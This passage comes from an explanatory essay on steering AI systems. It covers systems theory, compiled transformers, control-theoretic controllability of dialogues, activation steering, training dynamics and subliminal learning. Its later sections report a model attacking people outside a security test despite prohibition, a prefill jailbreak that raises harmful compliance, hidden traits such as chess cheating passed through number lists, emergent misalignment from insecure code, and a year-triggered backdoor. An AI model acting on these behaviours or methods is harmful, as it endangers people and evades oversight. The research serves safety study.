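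Soto-Astorga and Letelier set machines apart on different grounds. They call language models reactive, because a fixed rule computes each state from earlier ones, and they argue that a reactive system can respond to its surroundings but never help to make them. This is hard to reconcile with how agents now work, since an agent that rewrites a file and later reads it has helped to make its own surroundings. Soto-Astorga and Letelier could reply that the agent has no organization of its own to preserve, so nothing counts as an error for it. That may be true, but it repeats the argument about norms and doesn't show that a reactive system can't change the surroundings it later responds to.

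Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025) apply systems theory to AI more sympathetically in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*. They draw on Niklas Luhmann, a sociologist who extended autopoiesis from cells to minds and societies. For Luhmann, a mind consists of thoughts that lead to further thoughts, and a society consists of communications that lead to further communications. Zönnchen and colleagues suggest that neural networks are similar systems made of computations, closed in the sense that anything that reaches them must first become computation. They don't conclude that a language model is autopoietic, and they criticize several writers who have described technology or ChatGPT as autopoietic, because none of them shows how such a system would distinguish itself from its surroundings and then use that distinction in its own operations. Luhmann calls this step re-entry, and Zönnchen and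 colleagues doubt that language models do it or ever will.

The two camps disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Neither believes that a language model produces itself. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that the model is not an individual with something at stake, while Zönnchen and colleagues conclude that its computations follow on from one another by their own rules. Both can be right, since a thing can have its own rules of operation without having made itself.

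Zönnchen and colleagues also distinguish between strict and loose coupling of people to machines. A programming language couples them strictly because it spells out what the machine will do. Training data and prompts couple them loosely, because a prompt contains no exact instructions and the response depends on patterns the network learned from a large body of text. They accept that the same input will produce the same output once random draws are set aside. The looseness therefore lies in people's limited ability to predict the response, since the machine follows its weights as strictly as any other program.

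A simple Python program gives the same result on any computer with a working Python interpreter, because engineers built those computers and interpreters to run programs the same way. Within that large class of machines, the input determines the result regardless of the machine's structure, which Maturana thought no input could do. No similar standard makes different language models interpret a prompt the same way.

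An engineer cannot use any of these arguments to work out how many bits a prompt carries. An experimenter can lead a bacterium across a dish with sugar even though the bacterium is autopoietic, while a large language model, which is not autopoietic, can be very hard to steer. Self-production may well affect how long a change lasts, since a cell keeps replacing its own parts and may repair what an experimenter has done to it. A frozen network does not repair itself, so an edited weight keeps its new value until somebody changes it again.

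### Networks compiled from a program

A network built without training is the hardest case for the view that outsiders can't specify what a system represents. In 2023 Lindner, Kramár and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do.

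One of Tracr's example programs computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Its variable is_x is 1 wherever the token is x and 0 everywhere else. On the text "x a x x", is_x takes the values 1, 0, 1, 1, and the fraction is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. Tracr reserves a separate place in the residual stream for each variable. It sets the weights so that one layer writes is_x into its place and an attention layer averages is_x over the current and earlier positions. The programmer can say what each of these activations will be for any text, and what purpose it serves, before the network has run.

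Maturana could answer that the programmer has built a system rather than instructed one. An instructive interaction happens to a system that already exists, whereas the programmer decides what the system's structure is in the first place. This distinction is fair for a bicycle but much less clear for a network, whose weights are numbers in a computer's memory. Someone can load the compiled weights over the old ones in a network of the same shape. The new weights are an ordinary input to the memory chip, which is about as close to a perfect copier as engineers can make. A billion weights of 16 bits each come to 16 billion bits, and working memory chips of many different designs will all store exactly those bits. One can still say that the input "triggered" each stored bit, but the word no longer implies any limit on what an outsider can do.

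Another possible reply is that is_x stands for something only to the programmer. That is true of the name, since Tracr would have produced the same weights if the programmer had called the variable is_y, and the network would still have counted x's. But the variable's role is in the network, because the activation is 1 exactly where the letter x occurs and a later layer uses it to compute the fraction. The programmer chose that role, and the compiler built it into the network. Whether such a role is enough to make the activation a representation depends on disputed criteria, but if it is, an outsider has specified what the network represents.

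### Weights that anyone can write and nobody knows how to choose

Compiled networks do small jobs such as counting and sorting, because someone has to write the program first. Nobody knows how to write a program for holding a conversation or refusing to upload a malicious package, so there is nothing to compile. Developers get the weights for such abilities by training, which doesn't start from a description of how to do the job.

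In the XOR example, a person who can't see S can't steer the system, and a therapist is in roughly that position with a family. The developer of a language model, by contrast, can see all of S. They can copy it, save it, change any number in it, and run the result to see what happens on a particular input. But they have no way to work out which numbers would produce the behavior they want on *all* inputs.

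That ignorance does not depend on what the network is made of. Suppose a training run happened to arrive at exactly the weights that Tracr produces for counting x's. The two networks would be identical, but the programmer who used Tracr would know which activation marks the letter x, while the person who trained the other copy would still have to find out.

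## Which states and outputs an input can reach

A specificity figure measures how much difference an input makes, but not which results it can produce. A dial that selects among eight stations carries 3 bits whichever stations they are, so a listener can't use the figure to work out whether the radio picks up a particular station. In control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems from outside, the *reachable set* contains every state or output that some permitted input can produce from a given starting point. A system is *controllable* over a set of targets if, from every starting point, some sequence of inputs leads to each of them.

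### Two rooms and one heater

For simple systems engineers can work out the answer exactly. Suppose two rooms lose heat to the outdoors, and x₁ and x₂ are the number of degrees by which each is warmer than the air outside. Every hour the first room keeps half of its extra warmth and the second keeps 80%. An operator runs a unit that can heat or cool, and u is the number of degrees it adds in an hour. Written for both rooms at once, this is

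x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here A = diag(0.5, 0.8) holds the fractions that the rooms keep, and B shows which rooms the unit serves. If it serves only the first room, B = (1, 0) and the equations are

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.8 x₂(t)

The input does not appear in the second line. If the second room starts 10 degrees warm, it will be 8 degrees warm after an hour and 6.4 after two, whatever the operator does.

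Now suppose the unit serves both rooms equally, so that B = (1, 1). The operator can still bring the rooms to different temperatures, even though both always get the same u, because they return to the outdoor temperature at different rates. For example, if both rooms start at the outdoor temperature, the operator can make the first 1 degree warmer and leave the second unchanged. The operator first cools both rooms by 3.33 degrees. After an hour, the first room has recovered to −1.67 degrees relative to outdoors and the second only to −2.67. The operator then heats both by 2.67 degrees, which brings them to 1 and 0.

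Rudolf Kalman, one of the founders of modern control theory, gave a general test for this. After two steps from a start at zero, the state is AB u(0) + B u(1), so the operator can reach exactly those states that are combinations of the columns B and AB. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are independent of one another. A system with two variables is controllable if the matrix [B, AB] has rank 2:

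| Fractions kept | B | AB | Rank of [B, AB] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.8 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.8) | 2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

The last row describes a house whose rooms cool at the same rate. Any temperature difference between the rooms halves every hour, and the operator cannot affect it.

The rank depends only on A and B, so the system's structure determines what an outsider can reach, much as Maturana held. But the structure in the middle row lets an outsider choose any pair of temperatures.

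But the test assumes the input can be any size. If the unit can add at most 1 degree an hour, the first room can never get more than 2 degrees warm from a cold start, and the second never more than 5. Some states can also be reached but not held. The operator can bring the rooms to 1 and 0 but cannot keep them there, because a constant input always settles them in the ratio 2 to 5.

The operator in these examples knows A and B. Someone who doesn't can often still succeed by feedback, which means measuring the result and correcting the input. Take a single room that keeps an unknown fraction *a* of its warmth, and suppose the operator wants it 1 degree warm. Every hour they change the heating by a tenth of the remaining gap:

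u(t+1) = u(t) + 0.1 (1 − x(t))

The room settles at 1 degree with a heating input of 0.5 if *a* is 0.5, and with an input of 0.2 if *a* is 0.8. The rule works for every *a* from 0 to just under 0.9. A single rule for choosing inputs therefore takes all these rooms to the same temperature, although no single input would. Maturana's argument does not rule out this kind of control, because it compares systems under the same perturbation, and feedback gives each system a different one.

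### A conversation as a control process

Feedback makes some engineers hopeful about controlling AI. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that engineers made jet engines and chemical plants dependable without fully analyzing either, by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them during operation. They describe a conversation with a language model as a similar feedback loop, in which each reply changes the text the model receives next.

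Kalman's test does not apply to language models, however, because they are not linear. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to apply control theory to them, including to models like Mamba, which come closer to being linear than most because their layers use something similar to the equation for the two rooms. But the matrices in these models change with the input, so no single rank determines which states an input can reach.

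Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, avoid the problem by ignoring the model's internals altogether. They describe a dialogue with these parts:

- The opening text, x₀, is the starting point.
- The user's messages, u₀, u₁ and so on, are the inputs.
- The model turns everything written so far into a reply, x₁, x₂ and so on.
- A measurement, h, turns each reply into a value, y = h(x). If the user cares about length, h counts the characters.

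Cheng and colleagues treat a piece of text, not the activations, as what control theorists would call the state. They ask which values of y at least one permitted message can produce, first from one opening and then from nearly all openings, and set aside the problem of finding a good prompt.

Unlike room temperatures, a model's replies of a given length are finite in number, because the model builds them from a finite vocabulary. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are at most 10⁵⁰ replies of ten tokens. A score between 0 and 1 can take infinitely many values, so the replies must miss nearly all of them. Cheng and colleagues therefore allow a margin of error, γ. With a margin of 0.05, a reply that scores 0.35 counts as reaching a target of one third.

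### How many conversations are enough

Nobody can try every message, so Cheng and colleagues draw messages at random, run the dialogue and record which values turn up. They divide the possible values into N bins and prove that the sample is large enough if the number of runs, *m*, satisfies

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

Here *p* is the minimum probability for a bin to count as reachable, and δ is the accepted risk of missing such a bin.

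If a bin has probability at least *p*, a single run misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and all *m* runs miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this to δ and solving for *m* gives the second term. The first term is needed because *m* runs can fill at most *m* bins.

With 10 bins and both δ and *p* at 0.05, the bound is 104 runs. Dividing the same range into 100 bins raises it only to 149. Looking for rarer results takes more runs. With 10 bins, lowering *p* to 0.01 raises the bound to 528. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so the bound holds for any model of any size.

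Cheng and colleagues write that a target missing from the sample is unreachable with a probability of at least 1 − δ, but the theorem covers only results that the chosen messages produce with a probability of at least *p*. They suggest keeping N small in practice, for instance by using two bins, safe and unsafe, which takes 72 runs at the same settings. A model that gives an unsafe reply to one message in a hundred would give none in 72 runs nearly half the time. The test also draws messages at random, which an attacker would not do.

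To find the controllable set, Cheng and colleagues repeat the procedure from a sample of openings and keep only the values that turn up from every one. They allow a value in the set to be unreachable from up to a fraction α of all possible openings. In their example, three of four openings can lead to a sentence of 2, 3, 5 or 8 words, so those four lengths make up the controllable set when α is 0.25. They must sample at least log(εδ′) / log(1 − α) openings, where ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and δ′ is the risk of exceeding that limit. With α at 0.1 and the other two at 0.05, the minimum is 57 openings, each with its own batch of runs.

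### Asking for a formality of 0.25

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scored each reply. If the score was off, the model received an automatic message stating its score, the requested score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Each dialogue ended when the model hit the requested score or after five turns.

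Without examples in the request, none of the three models was fully controllable, and all leaned toward formal text. Cheng and colleagues then added five sample sentences to the request, ranging from "hey man how's it goin" at 0% formality to a sentence beginning "Kind sir" at 100%. With these examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn from at least 90% of openings, with 95% confidence, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

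In the transcripts, Qwen3-4B usually picked the sample nearest to the request and changed a few words. When asked for 25.65%, it first wrote a complaint about being tired of the weather, which scored 12.27%. After the correction it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. When asked for 96.31%, it kept writing replies that scored between 99.6% and 99.8%, and by the last turn it was repeating an earlier sentence word for word. These replies were not close enough to end the dialogue, but they still counted as reaching the target for the controllable set, where the margin was 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

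Feedback also worked less well than it does for a thermostat heating a room. The models often overshot the target, even though the feedback message gave both the score they had received and the target score. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, one turn with examples worked better than five turns of feedback without examples, but it worked worse for SmolLM3-3B.

Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights, without examples, and the larger ones covered more of the range of formality. The 14-billion model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. If the request and the result were both random, the average miss would be 0.33. The model's results did rise and fall with the request, but its average error was no better than if it had always written text with a formality of 0.5. All these models are small by current standards, so we can't infer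 much from these figures about how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

Being able to produce every output in a range is also different from producing the one requested. Cheng and colleagues asked two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, for pictures with a given color saturation. Both covered the full range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. A user could still get a desired saturation with a list of which requests produce which saturations, and the sampling procedure produces a list of that kind. Conversely, SmolLM3-3B was usually right when asked for an even or an odd number, but it did not count as controllable because it was less reliable from some openings than from others.

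### What the guarantee covers

Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the openings, messages and measurement the tester chose. Before the formality experiment, they checked by hand that some prompt could produce each of the extremes, 0 and 1. So when a model failed to cover the range, the failure was due at least as much to the messages in the test as to the model, and other wording might have worked. "Not controllable" here means not controllable with these messages. That is a much weaker result than the one for the second room, where no input could have helped.

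The choice of measurement matters just as much, because the same messages can control what a model says without controlling what it does. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a simulated replay of a July security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack people outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that adding evidence that the target was a real person made the model more likely to acknowledge, when asked, that an attack would do harm, but did not lower its attack rate. Even with an outright prohibition, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

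### States that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt can put a model into the internal state that activation steering produces. The function from prompts to activations is therefore not surjective, meaning that it does not reach every point in the space it maps into. This result bears on how researchers interpret steering experiments. Steering often changes a model's behavior easily, for example by stopping it from refusing harmful requests, and researchers sometimes take this as a sign that a clever prompt could do the same.

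Part of the reason is that prompts are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, whereas activations are lists of real numbers and fill a continuous space. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore isolated points with gaps between them, like whole numbers on a line. If someone starts at 3 and moves by a random distance, the chance of landing on another whole number is zero.

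But steering vectors are not random. Researchers usually compute one as the difference between a model's average activations on two groups of prompts. In the comparison with whole numbers, a step computed as the difference between two whole numbers would always land on another whole number. Similarly, if each group contains only one prompt, the steering vector is the activation for prompt *a* minus the activation for prompt *b*, and adding it to the activation for *b* gives exactly the activation for *a*. The theorem excludes this case by requiring at least two prompts in each group, but counting alone does not rule out that steering with larger groups could also produce an activation that some prompt produces.

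To deal with them, Mishra and colleagues use the fact that a transformer is *real-analytic* in its weights. This means that near any setting of the weights, a power series gives its activations exactly. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For instance, w² − 4 is zero only at 2 and −2, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range will almost surely be neither. The proof then goes as follows:

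1. Take any two different prompts, and let g(w) be the squared distance between the steered activation for one and the ordinary activation for the other, in a network with weights *w*. The two match only if g(w) = 0.
2. The steering vector is itself computed from the network's activations, so g is real-analytic in *w*.
3. There is at least one setting of the weights for which the two activations differ, so g is not zero everywhere.
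4. Developers start training from random weights, and such weights almost surely avoid the settings where g is zero. An earlier proof, on which Mishra and colleagues build, extends this to weights after any finite number of training steps.
5. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, and countably many events with a probability of zero still have a probability of zero together.

The proof covers networks whose units use smooth functions such as GELU, but not ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. In network B, the one-unit example with weight −2, inputs 1 and 3 both give exactly 0, a kind of coincidence that is improbable with smooth functions.

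Mishra and colleagues also consider a steering vector designed to match a particular prompt's activation at one position in the text. This is easy, since the vector only has to equal the difference between that activation and the original one. But they prove that the match almost surely fails at the next position.

Mishra and colleagues also tested the result on three models with about a billion weights or fewer. A search method that recovers a prompt from its activations, token by token, worked on all the ordinary activations but failed at the first token on all the steered ones. This search assumes the matching prompt is as long as the original, so they also tried longer prompts and several other methods of finding a match, without success. As they note, no search of this kind could cover all possible prompts, so the general claim depends on the proof.

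### Near matches and equal behavior

The theorem covers only exact matches. Cheng and colleagues faced the same problem with formality scores, because a countable set of replies must miss almost every exact value. They solved it by allowing a margin of error. Mishra and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether a prompt can bring activations within a small margin of the steered state. That question matters more in practice, because a prompt that came extremely close might have the same effect.

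In the experiments, a search for the tokens whose ordinary activations came nearest to the steered ones mostly returned the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. The nearest prompt was therefore not close enough to reproduce the steered behavior in these cases. The result also shows that a small distance between activations is a poor guide to behavior, since some directions affect it much more than others.

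Real computers store activations with limited precision. An activation made of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each can take 2³²⁷⁶⁸ different values. If the vocabulary has 2¹⁷ tokens, there are 2³⁴⁰⁰⁰ texts of 2,000 tokens. Because there are more texts than possible activations, some texts must share an activation, and counting no longer rules out a match at a single position. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover rounding. They repeated the experiment on a model that stores its weights in only 4 bits each and still found no match.

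Even a proof that covered near matches and rounding would apply only to internal states. A program that always picks the most likely token will pick the same one for a wide range of activations, so two quite different states can produce the same text. Mishra and colleagues found a similar result when they showed a model up to 64 examples of a harmful request followed by a compliant answer. With 32 or more examples, the model began to comply with new harmful requests, as it does under steering, but its activations had moved further away from the steered ones.

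In one place they summarize their result as showing that no real prompt produces the steered behavior. The proof does not support this claim, and their own experiments are evidence against it. They describe a simple attack that makes the model begin its answer with a cooperative word and requires no access to the model's internals. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 4% to 93%, compared with 99% for steering.

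The results support the conclusion that success with one method is no evidence of success with the other. Mishra and colleagues ran the same tests on a version of that model that its developers had trained to withstand disturbances to its activations. The trick failed on every request, but steering still worked on 91% of them.

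## What training fixes and what it leaves open

Training can stop a prompt from producing outputs it used to produce, as it did in that version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because it changes the weights that process every later prompt. The change depends on the network's current weights as well as the training example, since each training step, Δw = −η∇L(w), follows the slope of the loss at those weights. The same example can therefore change different networks differently, as it did with the one-unit networks A and B.

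### Two weights and one example

Take a network that multiplies its input by w₁ to get a hidden value, then multiplies the hidden value by w₂ to get its output, so that y = w₁w₂x. A trainer wants the output to equal the input, and shows the network the input 1 with the target 1. If the loss is half the squared error, one step changes the weights by

Δw₁ = η(1 − w₁w₂)w₂

Δw₂ = η(1 − w₁w₂)w₁

The expression in brackets is the amount by which the output falls short of the target. Each weight changes by this shortfall times the *other* weight, so the same example can change only w₂ in one network and only w₁ in another:

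| Start (w₁, w₂) | First change, with η = 0.1 | End of training | Output for x = 1 | Hidden value for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | (0, 0.15) | (1.62, 0.62) | 1 | 1.62 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.0375, 0.0375) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1.5) | (0.15, 0) | (0.62, 1.62) | 1 | 0.62 |

All three networks end up copying their input to their output, for every x and not only for 1, but their hidden values differ.

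If the steps are so small that the weights move continuously, an idealization called gradient flow, then w₁² and w₂² both grow at the rate 2(1 − w₁w₂)w₁w₂, so the difference w₁² − w₂² never changes. A network that starts at (1.5, 0) keeps a difference of 2.25 while the product w₁w₂ rises to 1. It ends at about (1.62, 0.62), the only positive weights that meet both conditions.

Real training takes finite steps, so the difference shrinks slightly. Each step multiplies it by 1 − η²(1 − w₁w₂)². With η = 0.1, the network ends at about (1.61, 0.62) instead.

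Larger networks have similar laws. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) derives three conserved quantities for a linear network with two hidden units, and *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proves such laws for bias-free ReLU networks of any depth. Doubling all the weights in one layer and halving those in the next doesn't change the function the network computes, or its loss. Because of this symmetry, gradient flow preserves the difference between the two layers' sums of squared weights. According to *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023), nobody has proved that the known laws are the only ones for networks with more than two layers, though numerical tests have found no others.

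In the two-weight example, training fixes the output from almost any starting weights. The exceptions are starts where w₂ = −w₁, such as (0.5, −0.5). From there the weights move to (0, 0), where the slope is zero, and the network outputs 0 from then on. Every other start leads to w₁w₂ = 1, because the algorithm measures the error in the output and keeps correcting it. It doesn't measure the hidden value, so that value still depends on the starting weights.

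Maturana could fairly point out that every change depends on the current weights, but every change also depends on the target. If the trainer had asked for 2 instead of 1, all three networks would have learned to double their input.

### Relabelling and real differences

Some networks differ only in how their hidden units are numbered. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's computation unchanged. A layer of 256 units has more than 10⁵⁰⁶ such orderings. So if a feature appears in unit 3 after one training run and in unit 17 after another, the difference in position alone does not mean that the two networks compute anything differently.

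The hidden values 1.62, 1 and 0.62 are a similar case. Each network's hidden value is proportional to the input, so the three values are like one length expressed in three units. If the hidden value represents the input in one network, it does so in all three.

The hidden value still has a different scale in each network, which matters when moving a tool from one to another. Adding 1 to the hidden value raises the output by 0.62 in the network that started at (1.5, 0), by 1 in the one that started at (0.5, 0.5), and by 1.62 in the third. Likewise, a probe that correctly reads the input from one network will give wrong numbers on the others until someone recalibrates it.

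Recalibration cannot remove a difference in which quantities two networks compute. Suppose both networks output a² − b². The first computes a + b and a − b and multiplies them, while the second squares *a* and *b* and subtracts. For a = 3 and b = 2, the hidden values are 5 and 1 in the first network and 9 and 4 in the second. If *a* is −3 instead, the first network's hidden values become −1 and −5, but the second's stay at 9 and 4. An observer can therefore read the sign of *a* from the first network's hidden values but not from the second's, although the outputs always agree.

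The two networks also respond differently to changes to their internal values. Setting a + b to 0 in the network that multiplies makes it output 0 for any inputs, while setting a² to 0 in the other makes it output −b². *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) likewise distinguishes networks that match in their outputs from the smaller group that also match under interventions on their parts.

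### A preference that passes through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from data that seems unrelated to that preference. They called this subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A *teacher* model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers. The experimenters discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and train a *student* model on the rest. The student is a fresh copy of the same base model and never sees the instruction. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names the owl.

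Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a cat-loving teacher, 25,800 number lists and the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked each student 50 versions of the question, 20 times each. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they trained all the weights, but 87% of the time when they trained only a low-rank adapter (LoRA). This kind of adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds a correction to each weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions the correction can use, which was one in this experiment.

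The student's starting weights mattered too. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists, written by Qwen. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The lists convey a love of cats mainly to a model that starts from the teacher's weights.

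A tiny network shows how this can happen. It multiplies an input of 1 by a shared weight *w* and sends the result to two outputs, one that doubles it and one that multiplies it by −3. With *w* = 1, the outputs are 2 and −3. Training a teacher copy of this network to produce 4 on the doubling output moves its *w* to 2, which also changes its other output to −6. A student copy that starts at *w* = 1 and learns only to match the −6 must also move its *w* to 2, so its doubling output becomes 4 even though it was never trained on that output. If the student's second output instead multiplies by +3, matching the −6 moves its *w* to −2, and its doubling output becomes −4, the opposite of the teacher's.

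Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that extends this to networks of any size, as Zhang and Chen (2026) explain in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that shows how each output the student imitates changes with each weight, at the shared starting point. The argument is short:

1. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ.
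2. A gradient step to reduce that difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ.
3. The inner product of this move with Δ is a positive multiple of Δ·JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|², a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative.

The student's first step therefore never leads away from the teacher, and it leads partly toward the teacher if the teacher's change affected the outputs being imitated. If the teacher took one small gradient step to reduce some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss, or at worst leaves it unchanged to a first approximation. This holds whatever the data are about. But if the student starts from a different point than the teacher did, the J in step 2 no longer matches the one in step 1, so the result is no longer a sum of squares.

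The theorem covers only that first step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens afterward in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the student still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

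In these runs, the step that matched the extra outputs also pointed toward better digit recognition about 78% of the time. The agreement was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). To test whether it mattered, Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits. The student still matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

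### How much depends on a shared start

In the digit experiment, a shared start seems to be necessary. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) call it a strict prerequisite in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, based on their own runs. They also derive a limit on what can pass through the extra outputs, since three outputs reveal the teacher's change in far fewer directions than three hundred would.

Language models are less strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of Pythia, a family of small open models, that differ in their initial random weights, in the order of their training data, or in both. As controls, they trained students on numbers from a model without the preference. They then counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did:

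| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the 19% is far above chance, so the effect does not require a shared starting point, though having one makes it much larger. In another model family, OLMo, models with the same initial weights but different training text did no better than models that shared neither. Shared initial weights therefore seem to matter little by the end of such different training.

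Part of the signal may lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as in the teacher's answers. This kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. It suggests that the link between a preference and its traces is close to random, so that only a model with the same weights can trace them back to the preference.

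Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the effect. Different models represent cats by different directions, which would explain why the numbers have so little effect on Llama.

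On this account, a preference should pass to the student only if a single added direction can produce it. Blank and colleagues found this pattern across 16 animals. In Qwen, for example, neither steering nor number training produced a liking for frogs or rabbits. But Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer for both animals in the same model, using a rank-1 adapter and a carefully chosen learning rate. At least some of those failures came from the training settings, not the preference itself.

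Subliminal learning isn't confined to low-rank adapters, although Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on them. They found the effect weak at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues traced the weakness at low ranks to the use of one learning rate for every rank, and they got strong transfer from training all the weights once they had 500,000 different lists. Nief and colleagues' more lasting result is that the effect can depend on context. They trained a Qwen student to favor wolves under a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. With a rank-8 adapter, wolves came up in 98% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 1% under Qwen's usual one.

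*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises the question of whether such a student has learned to like an animal or only to mention it readily. The teachers in these experiments always like the animal, so a student that keeps naming cats may have learned either.

That doubt is harder to maintain for the traits in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, a teacher model trained to count letters answered questions unrelated to counting or spelling. A student model trained on these answers improved its letter-counting score from 27% to 44%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 27%. Training a different set of the student's weights raised its score to 60%.

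In other experiments, the student learned from number lists and from the probabilities the teacher gave to the most likely tokens at each position. One teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such questions, and never for questions with a man's name or no name. Another teacher cheated in a chess environment, and its student tried to cheat in 58% of games. The untrained model tried in 11% of games, and students of teachers without this habit tried in at most 7%.

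A list of numbers can carry, rather than merely trigger, something as specific as a rule about women's names, provided the receiving model has the right weights. A trainer could not predict the effect of the lists by inspecting them alone. Feng and colleagues found that even knowing the student's starting weights would not be enough, because the trainer would also need to know the training settings.

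A student model's architecture also affects how much of a teacher model's hidden flaw it picks up. Zhang and Chen gave teachers a tendency to confuse trousers with sandals, then had students imitate only the teachers' answers about handwritten digits. Students with a narrow, fully connected network showed the flaw at 41% of the teacher's rate. Students with convolutional networks, which process images patch by patch, showed almost none of it.

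### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Training a model on something as ordinary as code can change it far more than the trainer intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained several models to write code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

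In one control, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so code training as such was not the cause. In the other, models trained on insecure code that was presented as educational did not change this way either. The second control is more revealing because the models still learned to write insecure code, but the reason for writing it was different. Trainers have since turned this into a deliberate technique called inoculation prompting.

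The loss in such training depends only on the code. A model can lower it either by learning to write bad code in answer to programming requests or by becoming more willing to harm people in general, since both produce bad code. As with the hidden value in the two-weight network, the examples do not determine which happens, so the outcome depends on the model's existing weights. When the stated purpose of the code is to teach students about security, there is much less reason to connect bad code with bad intentions, or whatever in the model corresponds to them.

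Later evidence fits this in part. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training and could predict from them how well aligned its answers would be afterward. They also tried different training schedules to find a solution that fit the narrow examples equally well without the wider misalignment, but found no strong case of one.

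Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) includes the abstract of a study in which a model adopted harmful goals after training on benign examples. The researchers trained the model on the goals of the good Terminator from the second film in the series. When they told it that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the goals of the bad Terminator. No training example linked that year to bad conduct. The model must have got the link from what it already knew about the films, so a person who checked the examples for harmful content would have found nothing to remove.

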